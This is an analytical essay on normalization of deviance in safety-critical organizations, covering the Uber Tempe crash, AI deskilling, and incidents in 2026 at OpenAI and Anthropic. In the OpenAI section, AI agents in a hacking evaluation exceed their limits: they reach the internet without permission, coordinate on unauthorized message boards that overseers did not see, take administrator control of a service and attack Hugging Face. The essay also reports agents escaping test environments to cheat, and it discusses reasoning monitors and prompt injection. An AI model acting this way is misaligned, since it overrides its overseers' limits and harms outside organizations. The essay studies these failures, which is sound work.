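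In both cases, the original reason for the access no longer applied, but nothing cancelled the access. Neither is a clean example of slow drift. The engineer's access passed to Kiro in one step, and the copies in Copilot lasted because of how the software stored them. Wang and colleagues define the type as a gradual extension, but some of their examples are better described as permissions with no end date.

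The researchers acknowledge that their figures cannot show how common the problem is. The collections contain only what journalists and volunteers noticed, and a forgotten permission that has caused no trouble is not recorded as an incident. The searches also missed relevant incidents. When the researchers examined 280 of the 2,775 records their searches had not picked up, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed roughly 230 in total. None of the 23 required a new category.

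### Lost skill

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how reliable automation leaves people unprepared to take over when it fails. Designers give people the job of watching the machine and stepping in when something goes wrong, but a machine that rarely fails gives them little practice in doing its work.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction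 and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something besides the use of AI may have changed. The patients could have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, and the centres performed many more examinations in the second period, which may have left the doctors more rushed or more tired. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it seems unlikely that they forgot in three months how to recognize an adenoma. They may instead have come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less actively without them, which would be a lapse of attention and perhaps easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A longer study that gave the doctors several months without AI could help to distinguish between the two explanations.

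An organization can lose skill even if no individual does. The refund company's experienced reviewers moved to other teams or left. If the company hires six new people after a large loss, they will never have judged a claim without first seeing the agent's answer, and nobody will be left to train them. The procedure may still allow a human to overrule the agent. Kasneci and Kasneci describe organizations that keep human oversight in name but lose the ability to examine a machine's recommendations.

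### Uber's test cars in Tempe

Investigators have unusually detailed records of drivers failing to supervise cars that mostly drive themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used the Autopilot system for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, he had the system on for 37 of 41 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car drove under a truck crossing the highway.

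That driver was a customer using his own car, but in Tempe, Arizona, Uber paid people to watch a system that everyone knew was unfinished. The company's Advanced Technologies Group kept 40 modified Volvos there, with 254 operators and 16 supervisors. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route with one operator at the wheel. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road outside a crosswalk.

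NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at 45 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to act. The operator had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before it. According to phone records, a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip.

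The operator could have seen Herzberg in time. On a later night, a police officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothes at the roadside from 637 feet away, more than nine seconds at 45 mph. The officer was expecting a pedestrian, so an ordinary driver would probably have seen the colleague later. But the investigators found that nothing had blocked the operator's view during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided it or made it less severe.

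The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The investigators also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and doing too little about complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

Uber had removed several defences before the collision. Volvo had fitted the car with its own warning and emergency braking systems, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because both companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's later simulations, its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.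 The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had also cut back from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, and that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Uber had installed a tablet that made monitoring the software simpler, so the change had some logic, but the NTSB concluded that it left the remaining operator with more to do and removed a safeguard. A colleague in the next seat could have watched the road and would almost certainly have noticed a television programme playing in the car.

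The cabin camera was the remaining check on the operator. Uber's rules banned operators from using phones while driving, on penalty of dismissal. The company said its managers checked videos at random, but it could not document how often, and the NTSB found that they rarely did. The operator had never received a reprimand, but with so few checks, that was weak evidence that she followed the rules. In the last quarter of 2017 she earned a performance reward for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

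If supervisors had watched a random two-minute clip of each operator every week, they would have spent only about eight and a half hours in total, or half an hour each. If an operator streamed television on one shift in five, one clip a week would have had about a 99% chance of catching her at least once in 20 weeks, roughly how long operators worked alone.

Nobody at the company was responsible for assessing the combined effect of these changes. The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations handled safety along with other duties. The table sorts the main steps by whether someone chose them.

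| Step | What the record shows | Decision or drift |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking switches off in self-driving mode | The companies considered the two systems incompatible | Decision |
| Uber's software does not brake hard when a crash is unavoidable | The design relied on the operator | Decision |
| One operator replaces two | Uber made the change less than five months before the crash | Decision |
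| Managers rarely watch cabin video | The company could not document how often they checked | Probably drift, though no earlier rate is known |
| Drug tests take place only sporadically | The operator had no test at hiring, during her employment or after the crash | Practice fell short of written policy |
| No safety division or formal plan | The company had none at the time of the crash | Neither, unless an earlier standard existed |
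| The operator watches her phone | She had driven the route 73 times | Complacency, but nobody knows when it began |

The three changes that removed the most protection at Tempe were decisions, though people often cite the case as one of drift. It fits Rasmussen's account of overlapping defences better than Vaughan's account of a standard that slips. The software left hard braking to the operator, which worked only if the operator was watching, and Uber had cut the number of operators in the car to one without making sure that person watched the road. Investigators ruled out impairment, so the drug tests were not a factor in the crash, but they show that other written rules had also lapsed in practice. An investigator would need records from the first months of testing to show that the video reviews had drifted, because managers may have been just as lax then.

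Uber ended its testing in Arizona in May 2018 and restored much of what it had removed. It put a second operator back in its test cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving. The last change suggests that engineers could solve the earlier incompatibility. According to Fortune, Uber also told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have recognized Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

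The investigators judged that these changes and a planned safety management system only began to correct the failings, and recommended that Uber finish setting up that system. They also found that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests when Herzberg died, and still had none twenty months later.

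## Anomalies at OpenAI before the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to. It was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. In the about six weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's staff had seen agents exceed such limits several times. The case is a closer test of Vaughan's theory than Uber's because OpenAI's staff saw the anomalies and investigated some of them, while Uber's managers rarely watched the videos that could have shown them what their operator was doing.

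### The warnings from May to July

Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. In the table, "leaders" means the people in charge of detecting and responding to incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they decided | What reached the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | OpenAI has described no decision | Apparently nothing about the board |
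| 27 June | Security responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | They were still unaware of the board a week later |
| 4–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July | The break-in, but not the board or its significance |
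| 11–13 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew of the intrusion | None | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Security staff followed up a new alert and connected it with Hugging Face | They stopped the evaluation | Top executives began to receive regular reports |

The May sighting is the least documented. OpenAI names neither the team nor anyone the team told. The sighting probably mattered more than it seemed to at the time, because OpenAI was then training the model behind the agents that later led the intrusion, and those agents had access to the message board and the internet during training. OpenAI later found in its records that serious cases of unauthorized communication had risen sharply during one of that model's training runs. Stopping the training in late May might therefore have changed the model itself, whereas stopping one evaluation in late June would only have ended that evaluation.

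On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. The responders found the source and understood much of what was happening, including that agents were leaving messages for each other and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. They apparently did not notice that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. One possible reason is that ExploitGym requires agents to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working.

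The response a week later was much firmer. Heavy use by the agents made the service fail late on 4 July, and the next day responders found the break-in and took the service offline. They closed the routes they knew about, and OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw. But the leaders did not know about the message board that their on-call staff had identified eight days earlier, and they seem to have treated the event as a break-in at one service that a repair could fix. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the messages. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board running later that day.

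Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's network at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. The Decoder, summarizing a timeline by Reuters, likewise reports that OpenAI understood its role only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

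Some press accounts merge the first two warnings into one. The summary of *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as seeing models escape in late May and letting the evaluation run. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) correctly places the advice to continue a month after the sighting. The merged version implies that one group saw the danger and accepted it, whereas in OpenAI's own account one team saw the May warning, on-call staff investigated a similar one in June, and nobody is known to have connected the two.

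### What METR could confirm

METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They accepted no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. No one at OpenAI is known to have noticed this traffic at the time.

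These findings are about the agents, and METR could add little about the people. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May sighting. The agreement also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm it. The account of who knew what therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements.

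METR gives a few organizational details, some of which only repeat what OpenAI told it. OpenAI said it had paused some evaluations after the failure on 4 July, and METR dates the approval to restart to 7 July. Researchers then launched experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents. The investigators also read the record of one agent from 26 June that had found a message board already in use, which supports OpenAI's statement that a board existed when its on-call staff looked into the alert the following day.

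Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. If the researchers knew this in May or June, knowledge of the anomaly had spread well beyond one team, and the company had grown used to it. But METR spoke to them after the intrusion, when OpenAI was already searching its old records, so they may have learned of it only then. The date they learned of it would be better evidence about normalization than any count of messages.

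### Two employees' warning

Two employees emailed top executives a more general warning months before the intrusion, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 (available as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). They wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

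The reporters had seen the employees' messages, so this is stronger evidence than recollection alone. The claim that nothing changed comes from the workers, who spoke anonymously. Two employees also said that colleagues had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognizes that it needs to improve its security faster. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

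Outsiders describe a similar reception. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The dispute did not involve agents in tests, so it shows only that OpenAI first responded to at least one security warning with irritation.

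The emails show that executives had heard that monitoring was inadequate, which complicates the idea that the organization hid its problems from its leaders. But the leaders of the incident response apparently had not heard that agents were already communicating and getting onto the internet. The people who knew this worked several levels below them, in different teams. A manager who knows only that monitoring is weak can tell herself that the weakness has had no consequences.

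### Whether it was normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance requires a prior standard, a departure from it, repetition without disaster and a changed standard. OpenAI clearly had a standard for its agents, since it describes their internet access as disallowed and their message board as unauthorized. It is less clear whether staff had a standard for how to respond when agents violated it. OpenAI has since begun to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which suggests that its earlier rules did not. Staff may still have had an unwritten standard, as they did at the refund company. To find it, an investigator would have to learn what OpenAI's staff did when agents broke out of a test in, say, 2025.

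The departures are well documented, but they recurred over a short period. Only 46 days passed between 26 May and the start of the intrusion on 11 July, and staff are known to have noticed something on three occasions. NASA, by comparison, accepted eroded seals for more than four years. Normalization happens to people, and three sightings, apparently by different people, gave them little opportunity to form a habit. AI agents work much faster than shuttles fly, which would be a good reason to count runs rather than days if the agents were the ones getting used to the anomaly.

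The last condition is the hardest to meet. The advice of 27 June is the best evidence for a changed standard, because staff who knew about the message board let the run continue. But nobody has shown that OpenAI would have stopped such a run earlier, and OpenAI had no equivalent of the booster engineers' calculated limit. On 5 July the staff reacted more strongly than before, but they were reacting to a service failure and a full break-in, which were certainly a bigger shock than a network scan. A group that is getting used to an anomaly should need a bigger shock each time before it acts, so the July response doesn't disprove normalization, but it doesn't support it either.

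The restart on 7 July resembles the shuttle program more closely. NASA's engineers repeatedly made a repair and flew again, assuming they understood the problem. OpenAI closed the escape routes it had found and resumed its tests, and agents got out again within hours. In both cases, the people who approved the next flight or test sincerely believed an incomplete explanation of what had gone wrong.

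Structural secrecy fits the evidence well. OpenAI does not suggest that anyone concealed the message board. It explains that new kinds of agent behaviour "do not always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing them can take several specialist teams. A security engineer who sees a network scan looks for a flaw to repair. A researcher who studies model behaviour might have been more alarmed that agents with separate tasks were helping each other, but there is no sign that one took part in the decisions of 27 June or 7 July.

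Production pressure also fits, but no published document shows that the schedule influenced the advice of 27 June or the restart. The executives' answer about the schedule is almost a textbook example of such pressure, though it came months before the intrusion and concerned monitoring in general. The model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a launch date could have affected it only indirectly, for example by making staff reluctant to interrupt the shared testing program.

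OpenAI was testing new models because it did not yet know what they could do, so surprises were part of the work. Unlike a company with a deployed system, it had no long clean record to cite. Expecting surprises helps to explain why an anomaly might not cause alarm, but it is different from having grown used to the anomaly.

### Missing safeguards, poor response or negligence

Another interpretation is that nothing drifted, because the necessary check was never in place. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies could simply read their agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had monitoring software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents,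 but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That estimate may be somewhat optimistic. For its review of past runs, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognize the behaviour seen in this incident, and a monitor designed before July might have missed some of it. An alert also needs someone to act on it. On 27 June an alert worked and people investigated, but the run continued. Missing monitors explain the decision to continue much less well than they explain why nobody noticed the traffic of 8 to 13 July.

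The check may have been missing because OpenAI had switched off several of its usual safeguards during the tests to measure the models' full ability, and relied on the closed environment to contain them. This resembles Rasmussen's account of overlapping defences, but a single decision to test without the usual safeguards is enough to explain it, without any gradual change in standards.

OpenAI mostly favours the second explanation, poor incident response. It says that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and passed them on contributed to the incident. This explanation accounts for both the June advice and the July restart. It is also convenient for a company, which can fix the problem with better escalation rules and never ask whether the testing schedule was reasonable.

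OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ slightly. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post says "should have". The advice to continue after the June alert looks mistaken even on the facts the responders had, because they had traced the alert to agents that were moving through the network in a test meant to be closed. Hindsight does make the alert easier to pick out. An investigator reading in August knows which one to look for, while the on-call staff may have had dozens of others that week, though OpenAI has not published the number.

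Knowing how staff had handled earlier alerts of the same kind would help to distinguish a bad decision from a habit. If, for example, they had received ten since January and had stopped the run after each of the first four but none of the last six, that would be good evidence that their standard had changed. If the June alert was the first of its kind, a few people misjudged an unfamiliar situation, and normalization doesn't help to explain their mistake.

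The third reading is that OpenAI was negligent. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called it reckless that testing continued after OpenAI had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint describes the intrusion as "entirely foreseeable" and blames inadequate safeguards and oversight (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*).

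The state's attorney general accused OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment and misleading the public about it, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, a Turkish report on his statement. This is closer to Vaughan's amoral calculator than to the engineers she described. But the complaint also blames a corporate culture that put growth and model development ahead of safety, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian account of the suit. The two accusations are legally compatible but describe different states of mind, because such a culture can lead people to take risks that they do not recognize as risks.

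The employees' emails are the strongest public evidence of negligence because they show that executives had been warned about monitoring and chose speed. They do not show that any executive knew agents had already escaped, but a company can be negligent even if nobody knew, as long as a careful company would have found out. Normalization would not excuse that negligence, just as it did not excuse the decision to launch Challenger.

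California's suit may also affect how common these events appear. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report citing NBC News, says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had made public. That would be far more than the three known sightings, but the incidents could have come to seem normal only if staff noticed them at the time. The Times article mentions other unauthorized internet access that OpenAI found only by looking back.

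These are allegations, and as of mid-November no court had tested them. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. These inquiries could still produce the records needed to decide between the readings. The most useful would be the notes behind the June advice, the approval of the July restart, and whatever the May team wrote to its managers.

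### Anthropic's test incidents

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organizations during tests. Anthropic had set up the evaluations wrongly, the earliest of which dated from April. According to Sabin, Anthropic was testing the models before deploying them, and Meta made a similar admission in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Google has also disclosed attacks of this kind.

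According to DT Next, the attacks at Anthropic, Google and Meta happened without the companies' knowledge. If that is right, Anthropic's case falls short of normalization at an earlier step than OpenAI's. Anthropic's tests were not supposed to reach real organizations, and its models departed from that standard more than once. But staff could not have revised the standard in response to breaches they didn't know about. The case is better described as a very low *d*, the share of failures that the checks catch. Anthropic's record looked clean for up to three months, but it was worthless as evidence because nobody was in a position to notice a failure.

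One newspaper phrase about three companies is weak evidence for that conclusion. Somebody at Anthropic may have seen unexpected outside traffic and assumed it was part of the test, as OpenAI's responders may have done. Anthropic also knew that its agents sometimes misbehaved in this general way. Shortly before the disclosure, The Decoder reported that, according to METR, Anthropic had described agents escaping from closed test environments to cheat on their tasks. Staff who have come to see such escapes as an ordinary nuisance could be slower to ask whether an agent had reached a real company's computers.

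The wrong setup could also have lasted simply because engineers often copy a configuration from an earlier test that appeared to work, and each apparently successful run would have made this one look more reliable. That would be closer to the small, reasonable steps Dekker describes than to the accepted anomalies Vaughan describes. Anthropic's logs could help distinguish between these possibilities. If an engineer noted the outside connections in April and left the configuration unchanged, the case would look much more like OpenAI's.

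## Whether AI developers are normalizing known risks

The OpenAI staff who let the evaluation continue in June were deciding about a single alert. Several writers make a broader accusation against AI companies, saying they have grown used to known risks and that this affects the products they sell and the safety policies they publish. If these writers are right, better alert procedures in one team would not help much, because the company's own standard would be slipping.

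### Agents with a known weakness

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger accused AI vendors of normalizing a known risk in their products. An AI agent reads emails, web pages and files while it works, and its language model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from those a stranger has written into one of these texts. Attacks that exploit this weakness are called *prompt injection*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the core of Rehberger's essay, which argues that models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved, yet more and more systems act on their output. According to Rehberger, this usually goes well, so vendors and their customers "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and become less cautious or skip human oversight.

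Willison, a programmer, worries about whether anyone will care about prompt injection until a headline-grabbing attack causes real economic harm. If customers won't pay for protection against a loss nobody has suffered, a vendor who delays a product to fix the weakness may lose sales.

A clean record is especially weak evidence that an agent can resist attacks, because most of the record consists of ordinary use. If only 20 of the refund agent's 10,000 clean requests contained a hostile instruction, only those 20 tested its resistance, and the agent could still obey one such message in seven. Attackers also change their methods after a failure, so even those 20 trials may be a poor guide to the next attempt.

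It is less certain that vendors have normalized the weakness in Vaughan's sense. Software engineers have long tried to stop untrusted text from triggering important actions, but a vendor may never have applied that standard to its agents. Claude Code had a clearer standard, since it used to ask the user before each action. When Anthropic replaced that default in August 2026, it had tested the new check against human approval, so it was relying on more than an absence of incidents. A better example for Rehberger would be a vendor that once required approval for every outgoing email, saw no attacks for a year, and dropped the requirement without testing anything. A vendor might also still consider the risk serious and accept it because agents sell well. Vaughan's theory would not describe that decision, because it is about people who no longer recognize that they are taking a risk.

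### Four mechanisms from three disasters

Barkett and colleagues accuse AI companies, as organizations, of normalizing known risks. They identify four mechanisms in past disasters: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They use the Challenger disaster to illustrate the first two.

Their example of structural secrecy is Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a relief valve stuck open on 28 March 1979 and a reactor partly melted. They argue that operators had become used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting them, and that contradictory instrument readings kept them from understanding the reactor's condition. However, the damaged reactor had been in commercial service for only about three months, so any habit that took years to form must have come from elsewhere, such as the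 plant's older reactor or the industry's training.

Barkett and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate eroded oversight. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. MCAS began as a minor feature for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable, much as the refund company kept raising its agent's limit. Boeing employees also did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the FAA. When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

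Production pressure is the most convincing of the four comparisons with AI laboratories, since the laboratories compete and governments treat AI as a matter of national security. Barkett and colleagues also claim that the burden of proof has already shifted to people who argue for caution. Three of the four works they cite as support were published between 2014 and 2018, before the current products existed, so those three can at most predict such a shift. Better evidence is that OpenAI executives answered a warning about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule, although this is only one company.

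The second comparison combines two problems. Barkett and colleagues say that companies treat good benchmark scores as evidence of safety, and that each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand more of the next one. But a poor benchmark can mislead a company about its first model, before it has any past releases to draw assurance from. A decision by Anthropic in February 2026 is also some evidence against the comparison. The company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A company reassured by its record would have had less reason to publish one.

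As examples of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left AI companies and complained publicly that products were taking priority. These departures are better examples of production pressure. Jan Leike, one of the researchers they cite, was an executive at OpenAI when he resigned in 2024, so the company's leaders almost certainly knew about his concerns. The message board is a better example of structural secrecy, because OpenAI's on-call staff had identified it but the leaders of its incident response had not heard about it.

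"Erosion" is a misleading word for the fourth mechanism, because AI developers never had a strong regulator whose independence could erode. The comparison with Boeing's self-certification is sound, since the companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. But this arrangement may be dangerous without being a case of drift, because it has existed from the start, like the hospital's lack of an error limit for its discharge letters.

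### How to tell learning from normalization

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their argument. The full record of normalization exists only after a disaster, and they write that "consistency is not proof". Engineers can measure a burned O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is an anomaly. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss the dangers openly, more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The same resignations and rewritten policies could also come from organizations learning under difficult conditions.

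A small episode at Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell whether a developer has learned from experience or let its standards slip. The company's first safety policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Something similar happened at Alaska Airlines, where a late wear test stopped being a violation once the interval had grown. But Anthropic disclosed the delay itself and said the short interval had led to rushed work. Whether the change was an improvement depends on whether the later evaluations were more thorough.

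Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test. Researchers would collect successive versions of AI companies' safety policies, record whether each change made them stricter or more permissive, and compare the dates of the changes with those of safety incidents and competitors' moves. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become more precise or stronger. If it is normalizing risk, its revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let the company adjust to its competitors should become more entrenched.

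### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a natural test case for whether AI developers are normalizing known risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI, notes that the policy was the first of its kind and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The voluntary policy originally matched levels of AI capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic pledged to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

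Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed for more capable models. For example, the research organization RAND considers full protection of a model against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

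The central argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but its comments to the press suggest that competition already matters. Firstpost reports that the company's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

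Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, describes something closer to learning than to normalizing risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, mainly to correct design flaws, and was not reacting to any recent rise in danger or disappointment about regulation. Williams and Freund explain one such flaw, which is that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if the declaration could force it to pause.

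On one point, the policy's history closely matches the prediction for normalization. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since 2026, competitors' conduct has determined the starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if others did less. It now starts from a lower level and promises more if others do more or if it has a clear lead.

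The rest of the history is more mixed. The table sorts the main changes up to May 2026 by direction.

| Version | Stricter | More permissive | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Evaluations every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed work |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programs | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
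| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Current security standard no longer covers theft by any sophisticated insider | Such insiders have little effect on the risk at this level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public reports on overall risk | No pledge to pause | Ambiguous thresholds, and competitors who may not stop |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | None; clarifies that the company may still pause | Readers found the wording unclear |
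| 3.2, April 2026 | An oversight trust can request outside review | None | None in the summary of changes |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear; redefines a threshold for novel weapons | To match the threat more closely |

The first two relaxations loosened rules about testing, while the next two loosened a duty to protect the models and a duty to stop. The additions also changed, from new capability thresholds to public reports and outside review. The May 2025 change fits Barkett and colleagues' test especially poorly, because the test has no category for relaxing a requirement when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that the standard first applied to one of its models, so the timing can be explained by a burdensome requirement taking effect, without a safety discovery or a competitor's move. The same may be true of the 2026 revision, since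 Karnofsky says the leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly complains that requirements changed "when inconvenient".

The revision also changed what Anthropic does when it cannot show that a model is safe. In 2025 it could not show that the biological risk was low, so it added safeguards. Under the new policy, it may still build a future model without being able to show that the model is safe. Similarly, by the end of the Challenger teleconference, missing data no longer counted as a reason to delay the launch. But Anthropic's managers announced their decision, explained it and compared it with the policy's original goals. Nobody at the refund company did this when raising the agent's limit. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and that the pledge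 had always been conditional. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept.

The February revision is therefore better described as a deliberate retreat under competitive pressure than as normalization of deviance. Anthropic had not come to see breaking its pledge as normal after doing so repeatedly without harm. The revision would still count towards normalization under the test, because the test counts any response to competitors. Normalization could later occur among the eleven companies with similar policies if they weaken their own promises simply because Anthropic's approach has become standard practice.

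There are also very few revisions to study, since Anthropic had revised its policy only eight times by 8 July 2026. Competitors release models so often that a revision soon after a release is weak evidence of a connection. If important releases come at irregular intervals, every 45 days on average, about half of all dates fall within 30 days after one. Chance alone would then place all four revisions that relaxed a requirement within 30 days after a release about 6% of the time.

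### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both companies then slowed down voluntarily, which simple normalization would not predict. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), after the Hugging Face intrusion the company paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

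The pauses look like learning by Barkett and colleagues' test, because they followed new safety information and delayed the companies in a race. Anthropic paused only six months after dropping its pledge, so it was still willing to stop without the promise. The old pledge might not have required this pause anyway, since it concerned capability thresholds, not accidents during tests.

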